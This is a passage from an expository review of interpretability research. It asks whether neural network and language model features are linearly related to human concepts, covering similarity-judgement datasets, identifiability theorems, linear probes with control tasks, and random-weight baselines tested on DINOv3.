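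The published SPoSE scores already serve as an informal standard observer. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses them as a "ground-truth human semantic space". *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) goes further and treats the dimensions as the latent structure of human cognition because they are sparse and non-negative. The fit can't establish this, because researchers imposed both properties to get readable axes, and a readable description of people's choices need not describe how people make them.

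### Labels and ratings

Researchers can also ask people what objects are like. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2005 study by McRae and others, in which hundreds of people named a total of 2,526 properties for 541 objects, such as a hammer being heavy or being a tool. Devereux and others later collected 5,929 properties for 638 objects. These lists record whether an object has a property, but not to what degree. The lists are also incomplete. Few people asked about a tomato will mention that you can throw it, and Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that someone may forget to say that a creature is an animal but mention that it is found in Florida.

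Ratings avoid some of these gaps because the researcher names the attribute. Hebart and colleagues used size ratings for the THINGS objects. Raters placed each object on a scale with nine reference objects, from a grain of sand to an aircraft carrier, and then refined its position between the two nearest. If we want to know whether a network represents size linearly, such ratings are a better target than a dimension that somebody later labelled "large", because we know what the raters were asked.

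However, a list of attributes includes only those its author thought of. Binder and others asked people to rate 65 attributes covering the senses, movement, emotion and social life, but no one can tell from the ratings which attribute is missing. The scale also matters, as it did for the days of the week. If people rate size on a scale from a grain of sand to an aircraft carrier, equal steps in the rating cannot be equal steps in metres, so a feature that is linear in the rating will not be linear in length.

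### Settings of an image generator

If a program draws the images, the scores can be its own settings, such as the angle of a chair or the position of a lamp, so disagreements between people don't affect them. The researcher can vary each factor independently, which is difficult with photographs, and knows the complete list of factors because nothing else in the images changes. The researcher can also check a method against known answers. Mahner and colleagues did this with artificial similarity tables built from known dimensions, with no images involved. Their method recovered the dimensions accurately when each object scored on only a few, but did worse when the dimensions overlapped heavily.

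But these settings describe the stimulus rather than the observer, so in colour terms they are closer to a light's spectrum than to the cones' responses. A person may not notice that a chair has turned by one degree, so a network that recovers the exact angle measures the scene more finely than people see it. Drawing programs also lack settings for many concepts people care about, such as whether an animal looks dangerous.

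Generated images also have the problem of scale, because a program can record a square's size as its side length or its area. They are therefore most useful for testing methods or answering questions about a physical property.

### How far people agree

In the THINGS experiment, people judging the same triplet agree only about two thirds of the time. This disagreement sets a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used the judgements to compare neural networks. They calculated the ceiling from 1,000 triplets that 30 people had each judged. For every person and triplet, they checked whether that person's answer matched the most common answer among the other 29. The answers matched 67.8% of the time, which gave the ceiling.

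SPoSE's 64% is impressive against that ceiling, but the ceiling applies to a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. People whom Hebart and colleagues showed the same triplet twice gave the same answer 86% of the time. That figure probably overstates their consistency, because the repeat came after only 16 to 20 trials and some people may have remembered their first answer. Even so, much of the disagreement seems to reflect lasting differences between people rather than carelessness.

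In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied these differences one concept at a time. They assigned each of 1,799 people a single target, either an animal or an American politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and saw each question twice. People gave the same answer both times 88% of the time.

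Marti and colleagues put the agreement between people at 50% on average, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the concept. The 33% is puzzling because, on a question with two possible answers, two people picked at random should agree about half the time even when opinion is evenly split. The figure therefore cannot be a simple rate of agreement.

The other analysis is more persuasive. It sorts people into groups with similar answers, and adds a group only when the differences can't be explained by people answering inconsistently. With about 100 people per concept, it found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. The chance that two random people shared a version was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. People were largely unaware of these differences, and tended to expect about two thirds of others to agree with them whatever the true figure.

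A second experiment with 1,000 people used yes-or-no questions about properties and found similar numbers of versions. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. Those who disagreed may have the same concept of a seal and just mean different things by "graceful". Similarly, two people may know the same facts about penguins but give different weight to habitat when comparing them with whales.

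Differences between people matter for a linear test if they change the span of the scores. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, distinguishes three kinds of difference. People may weight the same axes differently, their judgements may be other linear transforms of the shared axes, or they may react to particular items in ways that no shared axis predicts. Different weights leave the span unchanged unless a weight is zero, as does any other linear transform with an inverse. In these cases, a network could satisfy the criterion for two people who often disagree. Reactions to particular items would be a more serious problem, because they could give the two people's scores different spans.

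Higashi compared these possibilities on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. For faces, different weights were generally enough. Adjusting the weights using 20 of a person's odd-one-out judgements raised the accuracy of predicting their other choices from 58.8% to 65.0%. Allowing for reactions to particular faces did not help. For artworks, it helped to let some people's preferences be the opposite of most people's, such as preferring abstract pictures to figurative ones. These results are encouraging for a shared span, but most of the datasets concern what people find attractive or funny, and none includes comparisons of everyday objects.

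Some evidence also suggests agreement on a larger scale. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites work by Suresh and others in which people's conceptual structure was consistent across cultures. The two findings are compatible, since people could share a broad division into animals, tools and food while disagreeing about finches.

### Is there a complete list of human concepts?

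The three cone fundamentals are a complete list because any other curve measured from the same person's colour matches is a weighted sum of them. There is no comparable reason to think that a list of concepts is complete. Hebart and colleagues estimated that the number of SPoSE dimensions would level off at about 67.5 with unlimited data, but this limit applies to one method, one set of photographs and one question.

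Different sets of stimuli give different dimensions. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgements of 600 photographs of materials, including "green" and "repetitive". VICE gave about five for a set of 36 foods. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that a chef might classify foods differently from other people, and that their participants were online workers in the United States. The odd-one-out task also misses distinctions such as whether a mushroom is poisonous, which rarely matter to the choice because three random objects usually have little in common.

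The best argument for a short list is that Mahner and colleagues achieve 89% of the possible improvement over guessing with only 35 dimensions. But the remaining 11% could include many concepts that rarely affect a choice and are important when they do. Similarly, the Canon's average colour error was a poor guide to its error on the worst surfaces.

Without a complete list, a network can pass the linear test only for the concepts the researcher chose, as judged by a particular group of people. A network that passes on 66 concepts may fail on the next one. But if a network's features do not linearly predict how dangerous an animal looks to people, adding more concepts to the list will not change that.

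Researchers could still agree on a standard list of concepts, which would make their results easier to compare. But the 1931 commission chose axes for a span that experiments had already measured, whereas a committee on concepts would have to choose the span itself.

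## Why would training make features linear in human concepts?

Researchers keep finding concepts that are roughly linear in a network's features, even though nobody chooses those features. Training adjusts the network until it gives the right outputs, such as the label for a photograph or the next word of a text, and the features are a by-product. There is no obvious reason why they should be linear in anything people care about, and researchers have used several theorems to try to explain the pattern.

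### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea goes back to 2013, when Mikolov and others studied analogies in word embeddings, the vectors that a program learns for words from large amounts of text. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen", as if one direction stood for the difference between male and female.

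The linear representation hypothesis extends this to concepts in general, and holds that networks represent them as directions in the space of features. Its modern statement comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept as anything that can vary while everything else stays the same, such as whether a text is in English or French. They also separate three things that people mean when they call a concept linear:

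- The vectors of words that differ only in the concept all differ in the same direction.
- A linear probe can read the concept from the features.
- Adding a fixed vector to the features changes the concept in the output, for instance from English to French, and leaves other concepts alone.

The weak form of the criterion is about probes, but for a language model the first property leads to the second. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector of features f(x), and it stores a vector g(y) for each word y that could come next. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), a rule called the softmax. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

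log [P(queen) / P(king)] = f(x) · (g(queen) − g(king))

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the features. If g(queen) − g(king) points in the same direction as the difference for every other female–male pair, the same weights give the log-odds of the female word over the male word for every pair, up to a positive scale factor.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using pairs of words that differ in each concept. For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the difference between the two words lined up with it. The differences lined up much better than those of random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the male-to-female vector to the features for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". These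 results show a strong tendency toward linearity rather than exact linearity. Ten of the concepts are about verbs, so the results provide little evidence about whether a network linearly represents something like how dangerous an animal looks.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Suppose we multiply all of a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix and its features by the inverse transpose of that matrix. Every dot product and every output stays the same. The outputs therefore determine the features only up to a linear map, which leaves the angles and distances between features undetermined. Under this change, differences between features are multiplied by the same matrix as the features, while probe weights are multiplied by the same matrix as the word vectors. This is one reason *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats the hypothesis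 as a family of separate claims.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, if the outputs are diverse enough, a network's output probabilities determine its features up to a linear transform. Their theorem covers any network that ends in a softmax over dot products, including most image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2.

Take two networks with M features each that give the same probabilities for every input. Call their features f and f′, and their output vectors g and g′. For any two outputs a and b, the ratio of the probabilities is the same in both networks. Taking logarithms, as with "queen" and "king", gives

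(g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x)

Now choose M such pairs of outputs. Put the M difference vectors from one network into the columns of a matrix L′ and those from the other into the columns of L. The M equations become

L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x)

If both matrices are invertible, then

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x)

The matrix in front of f(x) doesn't depend on the input, so the same invertible linear map converts one network's features into the other's for every input.

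For example, consider two classifiers with two features and three labels.

| | Cat | Dog | Bird | Features of one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network's output vectors | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Second network's output vectors | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |

In both networks, the log-odds are 3 for dog over cat and 1 for bird over cat. For any photograph, the second network's first feature must equal the first network's first feature minus the first network's second feature, and the second feature must be the same in both networks.

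If we remove the label "bird", the outputs determine only the sum of the second network's features. Its second feature could then be the cube of the photograph's brightness, as long as the first feature keeps the sum the same, so there may be no linear map between the networks. A network with M features therefore needs at least M + 1 possible outputs to guarantee a linear map.

Language models easily have enough outputs. LLaMA-2, for example, has 32,000 possible outputs, which are words and word fragments, and only a few thousand features. Image classifiers may have too few. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, which is enough for ViT-B/16, with 768 features, but not for ResNet-50, with 2,048. ResNet-50's outputs fix at most 999 combinations of its features and leave the rest free.

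Similarly, when Wright and Guild measured colour matches with different primaries, a matrix converted one set of results into the other. The result also means that if a linear probe can read a concept from one network, a linear probe can read it from any other network the theorem covers. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a 2024 theorem of this kind, in which a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. Whether a concept is linear then depends on what the network outputs, not on the random weights training started from. But the theorem doesn't determine which of the two cases holds for a given concept.

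Real networks never have exactly the same outputs, and the argument is sensitive to small differences because it uses logarithms. If one language model gives a rare word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, they will behave almost identically, but the natural logarithms of those probabilities differ by 6.9. So Roeder and colleagues also checked how close trained networks come to a linear relation. With small image networks, the relation became closer to linear as they used more training data or larger networks. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were much closer to being linear maps of each other than three earlier layers were.

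That agrees with the theorem, which covers only the features that enter the softmax directly. It may also help explain why Wang and colleagues found that the convolutional layers of similar networks matched so little.

### Recovering the variables behind the data

Two networks' features can agree without being linear in anything outside the networks. A theorem that connects features with the world has to assume something about how the data arose. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) assume that every image starts as a short list of numbers z, the latent variables, which might include an object's position and size. An unknown process turns z into the image x. They prove that, under certain conditions, a network trained only to classify the images has features that are linear in z.

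The reason is easiest to see by putting the world in the place of the second network. In their model, each class c has a centre v(c), and the latent variables of its members scatter around that centre with a density proportional to exp(κ v(c) · z), where κ controls how tightly they cluster. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the true log-odds of class a over class b equal to κ(v(a) − v(b)) · z. A perfectly trained classifier outputs the true probabilities, so

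(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = κ(v(a) − v(b)) · z

This has the same form as the equation for two networks, and the rest of the argument is the same. The network recovers z up to a linear map because the model of the data makes the log-odds of the classes linear in z.

| Assumption | Is it realistic? |
|---|---|
| Each class scatters around its centre equally and in the same way in all directions | Doubtful, because some classes vary much more than others |
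| The latent variables lie on a sphere | Mainly a mathematical convenience |
| Different latent variables always produce different images | Fails when something is out of sight, such as the far side of a car |
| There are many classes with well-spread centres | Plausible for large sets of labels |
| The network has as many features as there are latent variables | Doubtful |
| Training finds the best possible network, with unlimited data | Never exactly true |

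To see why equal scatter matters, suppose body weight is the only latent variable and follows one bell curve for cats and another for dogs. If the curves are equally wide, the log-odds of dog over cat are a linear function of weight. But dogs range from chihuahuas to Great Danes, so their curve is much wider, and very light and very heavy animals are both probably dogs. The log-odds then include the square of the weight, and a classifier that gives the right probabilities needs features that a linear readout can combine to produce that square.

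Reizinger and colleagues ran simulations with 100 classes and five latent variables, and a linear map from the features predicted 99.8% of the variance in the latent variables. The figure fell to 82.1% with twenty latent variables and to 65.5% with five tightly clustered ones, although the assumptions about the data still held. When the shape of the scatter changed, the figure was 99.6% in one case and 85.4% in another.

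They also trained networks to classify objects in standard sets of test images with known factors such as position, size and camera elevation. Linear predictions from the features of one type of network had correlations between 0.71 and 0.99 with the true factors. For some factors, training added little. The correlation for a shape's horizontal position was 0.99 using the features, but it was already 0.92 using the raw pixels. The size of an object in another dataset is better evidence that training matters, because the correlation rose from 0.21 for pixels to 0.99 for features.

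The test closest to human concepts used ImageNet photographs that people had labelled for factors such as whether an object looked darker than usual. Linear probes predicted most of these labels better than chance, but probes on untrained networks or raw pixels also did so for some factors, including brightness. Reizinger and colleagues think these labels are probably not the true latent variables. Better-than-chance prediction is also a much weaker result than the theorem guarantees.

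Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, use this theorem to explain why concepts are often linear in networks. They acknowledge that its requirement for equal numbers of features and latent variables is a problem, because they expect the world to have far more latent variables than a network has features. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, likewise assume that a model's features are linear in its concepts and that the concepts greatly outnumber the features.

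In that case, as with the earlier feature that was the sum of two scores, the features can be exactly linear in the latent variables without any linear probe being able to recover all those variables exactly. A probe may still recover them approximately if only a few concepts apply to any one input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that the number of concepts a layer can store in linearly readable form can grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

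### Next-word prediction

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a related result for language models. They assume that a set of hidden concepts, each with a limited number of possible values, generates both the text so far and the next word. If training succeeds perfectly and some further conditions hold, then

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b

where the square brackets stand for a list with one entry for each possible combination c of concept values, and p(c | x) is the probability of that combination given the text. With 27 yes-or-no concepts, the list has about 134 million entries, so thousands of features cannot determine all of it.

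The features are also linear in the logarithms of probabilities, not in the concepts. Suppose one French text has a 1% chance of being English and another has a 0.01% chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −4.6 and −9.2, although a person would label both texts French. A linear probe may classify both texts correctly, but its output reflects how strongly each text supports the label.

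The theorem needs several conditions, some of which are hard to accept:

- The next word depends on the earlier text only through the concepts. If a story mentions an invented name, the concepts must then include that name, because the story may repeat it.
- The text and the next word together almost completely determine the concepts. Liu and colleagues themselves note that a speaker's intent or tone may leave no visible trace.
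- There are more possible next words than features, and their output vectors are diverse enough, as in the theorem about two networks.
- The words used in the proof barely differ in what each one, by itself, reveals about the concepts, and knowing which of them comes next barely changes the probabilities that the text gives. This is not true of "hello" and "bonjour", and the proof needs thousands of suitable words.

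The last condition requires the differences in what individual words reveal about the concepts to be small, but the matrix A is built from these same differences. Making the error smaller therefore also tends to shrink the term that links the features to the concepts.

To test a consequence of the theorem, Liu and colleagues used the 27 concepts from Park and colleagues. They computed a direction for each concept, the average difference between paired words' features, and compared it with the weights of a linear probe. In the LLaMA-2 and Pythia model families, each probe aligned much more with its own concept's direction than with the others. This is only weak evidence for the theorem, because they computed the directions and the probes from the same pairs, and a probe that separates two groups usually points roughly along the difference between them.

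### Are the latent variables human concepts?

None of these proofs shows that the latent variables are human concepts. Liu and colleagues define them as human-interpretable concepts. Klindt and colleagues call interpretability an optional assumption, and the theorem they present holds without it.

To get from latent variables to a human concept, we must also assume that the concept is linear in those variables. Suppose the latent variables include an animal's size and how far it bares its teeth, and people judge danger by the product of the two. A linear probe for danger would fail even if the network recovered both variables perfectly.

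In the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, the relevant scale is the one that makes the log-odds of the training classes linear, which may not be the scale on which people judge size.

For some human concepts, however, linearity follows from the softmax alone, without any assumption about latent variables. If people labelled the training photographs and the network learned to predict how often they would choose each label, the log-odds that a person says "dog" rather than "wolf" are a weighted sum of the last layer's features. Similarly, the log-odds between any two next words are linear in a language model's features. So if a prompt asks whether an animal is dangerous, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are linear in the features, but the same is true of any other yes-or-no question. The latent-variable theorems are needed for concepts that the outputs do not directly express, which is where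 their assumptions matter most.

### Circles, categories and red squares

Some concepts, such as the day of the week, cannot be linear in the features if we score them with a single number. Yao and colleagues cite evidence that language models use circular arrangements to compute with days and months, and that no single direction is enough.

An object's orientation poses the same difficulty, because a chair turned by 359 degrees looks almost the same as one turned by 1 degree. Reizinger and colleagues therefore left periodic factors out of their tests.

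The usual reply is that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. Yao and colleagues note that an invertible linear map takes planes to planes and lines to lines, so a planar feature is compatible with the hypothesis. For example, the sine and cosine of the chair's angle can both be linear in the features. This is a good reply, but the right coordinates depend on the object. A plain square looks the same after every quarter turn, so its features can vary only with quantities that also repeat every quarter turn, such as the sine and cosine of four times the angle. These are not linear in the sine and cosine of the angle itself.

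Allowing more coordinates also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. Suppose we give each day of the week its own score, which is 1 on that day and 0 on the others. Any arrangement of seven points, whether a circle, a line or a random scatter, is then linear in the seven scores. A good fit is therefore evidence that a network shares the human concept only if it uses a small number of coordinates that the researcher chose in advance.

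In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extend the hypothesis from pairs of opposites to categories, such as kinds of animal. They propose that the members of a category form the corners of a triangle or a higher-dimensional shape, and report evidence from more than 900 concepts in two families of language models. A post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, objects that the same shapes appear even where the theory gives no reason to expect them.

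A different problem arises when several concepts apply to one picture. Klindt and colleagues found that adding a network's features for an image of an elephant to those for an image of a pink ball gives roughly the features for an image containing both. The same was true of photographs of a dog and a cat, but not when they added pixels instead of features. But if features were exactly additive, a picture of a blue triangle and a red square would have the same features as one of a red triangle and a blue square, because both contain blue, red, a triangle and a square.

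People easily tell these pictures apart. If a network can too, its features cannot be exactly linear in those four scores. Scoring "blue triangle" as its own concept would restore linearity, but ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 scores instead of 20.

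## What does an accurate linear probe show?

The theorems about training give some reason to expect linear probes to work on trained networks. But probes often work on untrained networks too, so a high score means little without a baseline.

### Fitting and testing a probe

To fit a probe, a researcher runs the stimulus set through the network and records the features at one layer. The network's weights stay fixed, so the probe can use only what the features already contain.

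If the concept scores are numbers, the usual method is ridge regression. It picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ [y(x) − w · f(x) − b]² + α‖w‖²

The first part is the total squared error over the inputs used for fitting. The second part penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, α. Without a penalty, a probe with more features than inputs could reproduce any scores, as with the earlier list of phone numbers. For yes-or-no concepts, researchers often use logistic regression instead, which turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability.

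The forward fit is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error on the test inputs to the variance of the scores. A perfect probe has a forward fit of 1, and a probe that always guesses the average score has a forward fit of 0. Some papers instead report the correlation between predicted and true scores, which is a higher number for the same probe. A correlation of 0.94 corresponds to a forward fit of about 0.88.

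The choice of layer and penalty can change the result a good deal. If a researcher tries twelve layers and reports the best test score, part of that score is luck. The standard remedy is to choose the layer and penalty by cross-validation, using only the fitting inputs. The researcher divides those inputs into, say, five parts, fits the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for scoring.

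### Thermometers

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) brought this method to computer vision at about the same time as other researchers began using it on language. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures a layer without affecting it. They fitted linear classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes at successive layers of ResNet-50. The error rate fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they list. Later layers cannot add information about the photograph, because the network computes them from earlier ones, so the lower error means that the information became easier for a linear classifier to use.

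Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features might fit even random labels, so they used fewer features and tested the probes on held-out inputs. These precautions guard against a probe that memorises particular inputs, but a probe can still be accurate because the features were already useful before training. In another of their experiments, on handwritten digits, a probe's error was 8% on the raw images and 2% on the features of a small network with random weights.

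### Control tasks

A probe can also do well by learning the task itself from simpler information. In English, for example, "dog" is nearly always a noun. If the features identify the word, a probe can memorise each word's usual part of speech, even if the network represents nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test how much a probe relies on memorising words. As a control for part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and fitted a probe to predict these tags. No network could have learned the random tags from text, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tagging task minus accuracy on the control task.

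Researchers tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. As a baseline, they fed ELMo's word vectors into a network with random weights.

| Probe | Features | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
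| Linear | Random weights | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The non-linear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but could memorise almost anything, which is another reason to prefer linear maps. But the linear probe still learned 71% of the random tags. When Hewitt and Liang restricted it to ten directions in the features, its accuracy on random tags fell to 64.0%, while its accuracy on real tags stayed at 97.0%.

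A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than a probe on features from random weights. The control task suggests that the second-layer probe depends less on recognising individual words.

However, a control task does not fully separate the probe from the features. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that features may contain the information needed for a random task, because each random tag depends only on the word, and the features represent the word. The paper's own probing method learned 74% of the random tags, although its other tests suggested that this method was more selective than the alternatives. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a description of the labels can be, given the features. A probe that has to memorise a long table needs a long description, and researchers do not need to tune the probe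 first.

For photographs, a control task would have to assign the same random score to every photograph of one kind of object. If each photograph had its own random score, no probe could predict the scores of new photographs, so the control would always look reassuring.

### Why a wide random network passes

Control tasks test what the probe can do by itself, but they don't address the earlier concern about large collections of random features that Kutluozen and colleagues drew from a sampling argument.

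Suppose each feature is a simple function with random settings, such as a cosine wave with a random direction and frequency. Write ψ(x; ω) for the function with settings ω. Many smooth quantities z(x) are equal to a weighted average of all such functions:

z(x) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ(x; ω)

where β(ω) is the weight for each setting. A network with d random features has a random sample of d of these functions. A linear probe can therefore estimate the average from the sample:

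ẑ(x) = (1/d) [β(ω₁) ψ(x; ω₁) + … + β(ω_d) ψ(x; ω_d)]

This works for the same reason that a poll of a thousand people can estimate a country's opinion. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where d is the number of features, no feature exceeds K in size, and the average of β(ω)² is at most R². Doubling the number of features halves this bound, and the argument does not involve training.

Nikolaou and colleagues showed earlier that some function can recover any concept the text determines from a language model's features. Here the function is linear, but the quantity has to be smooth enough for R to be finite, and R can still be very large. If K is 1 and we want a squared error of at most 0.01, the bound requires 10,000 features when R is 10 and a million when R is 100. R may be small for the position of a large object, but whether a photograph shows a dog is a very complicated function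 of the pixels. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, so a researcher with a few thousand images may not find them.

### Reverse fit, ceilings and spectral concentration

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the features' variance the concepts account for. In a "linear world model", their version of the strong form, it is most of the variance. The reverse fit comes from running the regression backwards, from concept scores to features:

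reverse fit = 1 − E‖f(x) − A y(x) − m‖² / E‖f(x) − E[f(x)]‖²

Here E is the average over inputs, and A and m are the matrix and constants that best predict the features. The numerator is the variance of the residual, and the denominator is the total variance of the features.

Suppose a layer has 768 features. Twelve of them are exact copies of twelve independent concept scores, and the other 756 have the same variance but are uncorrelated with the scores. A linear probe recovers every concept perfectly, so the forward fit is 1. The concept scores explain only 12 of the 768 features, so the reverse fit is 12/768, or 1.6%.

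A reverse fit of 1 may be impossible for any set of twelve concepts. A linear map from twelve scores can only produce features that vary in at most twelve directions. The reverse fit therefore can't exceed the share of the total variance in the features' top twelve principal components, which are the directions in which they vary most. If only ten of the scores are independent, only the top ten components count. For example, if a network's components have variances of 50, 30, 10 and 10, two concepts can account for at most 80% of the variance. This limit comes from the network's features, not from disagreement between people as a noise ceiling does.

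Spectral concentration is a related measure that uses the same leading components but weights them equally. It is the average share of each component's variance that the concepts predict linearly. If two concepts predict 90% of the first component's variance and 50% of the second's, the spectral concentration over those two components is 0.7.

### A simulation with known answers

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried these measures on a small artificial problem. The two coordinates of a point in a square determined each input. The network received the values of 256 random cosine waves at that point, not the coordinates themselves, and computed 1,024 features from those values. The researchers left one version's random weights unchanged and trained two others to output the coordinates through a linear readout. They trained one of those two with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a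 little at every step.

| Network | Forward fit | Reverse fit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |

The forward fit does not distinguish the three networks. The random network reached a forward fit of almost 1 with only about 100 features, as we would expect from the sampling argument.

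Weight decay probably matters because small features need large readout weights. If a coordinate makes the features vary by only 0.01, the readout must multiply by 100 to recover it. Weight decay penalises such large weights, so training favours features in which the coordinates produce most of the variation.

In a separate run, the network without weight decay had a reverse fit of 0.79 against a ceiling of 0.80, so its two leading components were almost entirely linear in the coordinates. The reverse fit was below 1 because about a fifth of the network's variance lay in other directions. Spectral concentration, which ignores those directions, was close to 1 with or without weight decay. It was also fairly high for the random network (0.71), so it is less useful here for spotting random features.

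Both networks were trained only to report these two coordinates. We should expect a network trained for many tasks to behave differently.

### DINOv3 on drawn scenes

Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3-B/16, a vision network that Meta trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. They used SVG-World, a set of scenes drawn by a program, 10,000 in an underwater style and 10,000 in a Wild West style. Each scene has four people and two animals. The concept scores were the positions of these six figures, with two numbers for each. The features came from the network's 768-number summary of the whole image. The comparison network had the same design but random weights.

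| Measure | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward fit, fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward fit, penalty chosen by cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse fit | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of ceiling reached (underwater style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

More than half of the trained features' apparent advantage over random features in forward fit came from the fixed penalty on probe weights. The random features had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so a probe needed larger weights to read them and incurred a larger penalty. A study that used only the fixed penalty would greatly exaggerate the effect of training.

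With the fixed penalty, the random network did worst on the animals, where its forward fit was 0.17, compared with 0.41 for the people. The animals are small, so their positions affect few pixels and are harder to pick up from random features.

For the underwater scenes, the trained network's reverse fit was 0.21 and its ceiling was 0.61, so the share was about a third. Its position information was also more concentrated, since 17 principal components held 90% of the variance that the positions predict, compared with 55 to 59 for random weights. Even a network that perfectly tracked everything in the drawings would have a reverse fit below 1, because the test left out the people's skin colour and the direction they face, which also vary.

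These results look less impressive when compared with those for raw pixels. When Kutluozen and colleagues shrank each image to 32 by 32 pixels and fitted a probe to the colour values, the forward fit was 0.995, higher than for DINOv3. The reverse fit was 0.17, about the same as DINOv3's, and the pixels reached 42% of their ceiling.

If an image contains a single white dot on a black background, we can find the dot's horizontal position by multiplying each pixel's brightness by its horizontal coordinate and adding up the results. That calculation is a linear probe. The figures in SVG-World are more complicated than dots, but each moves within its own lane and keeps roughly the same appearance, so training did not have to make position linear for these scenes. A random network blurs the position information that is linear in the pixels, while the trained network keeps or recovers most of it.

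Other networks gave broadly similar results. In all six vision transformers tested, including DINOv3-B/16, the reverse fit was 0.145 to 0.235 higher with trained weights than with random ones. ResNet-50, which has a different design, had a forward fit of 0.95 with random weights and 0.93 after training. The paper leaves ResNet-50 out of its overall counts because part of its normalisation was uncalibrated in the random version, but it is still a clear case of an untrained network passing a probe.

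The largest DINOv3 model had a better forward fit than the smallest (0.91 versus 0.86) but a worse reverse fit (0.17 versus 0.26). A linear probe recovers positions more accurately from the larger model's features, but position accounts for a smaller share of those features' variance.

### Changing the style

Kutluozen and colleagues also fitted probes on scenes in one drawing style, underwater or Wild West, and tested them on scenes in the other, mainly using features averaged over patches of the image. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for a network with random weights.

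The paper treats this as its best evidence for a linear world model, because the gap between trained and random weights stayed at about 0.4. It is good evidence that training produced something the styles share. But correlation ignores errors of scale, so it overstates how well one linear map works on both styles. Without adjustment, the probe on the summary features had a fit of −58.8, far worse than guessing the average. After the researchers rescaled its output using half the images in the new style, the fit was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with about 0.9 within a style. With random weights, the rescaled fit was 0.01 and 0.02.

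A probe fitted on both styles together might do better, since some probe weights could work for both styles even though fitting on either one alone wouldn't find them. Training also didn't help every network much. For CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, the correlation across styles was 0.34 after training and 0.31 with random weights.

### Faces and simple shapes

CelebA is closer to human concepts because its celebrity photographs have 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person is smiling. On 20,000 of these photographs, training made a clear difference on every measure. DINOv3 and CLIP had forward fits of 0.39 to 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for the same models with random weights. The trained models reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, and the random versions reached 7% to 11%.

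A forward fit of 0.4 is still far from exact linearity, although the features separate the labels somewhat better than this number suggests. A yes-or-no label jumps from 0 to 1, but a weighted sum of features usually changes gradually, so a probe may classify most faces correctly and still have a sizeable squared error.

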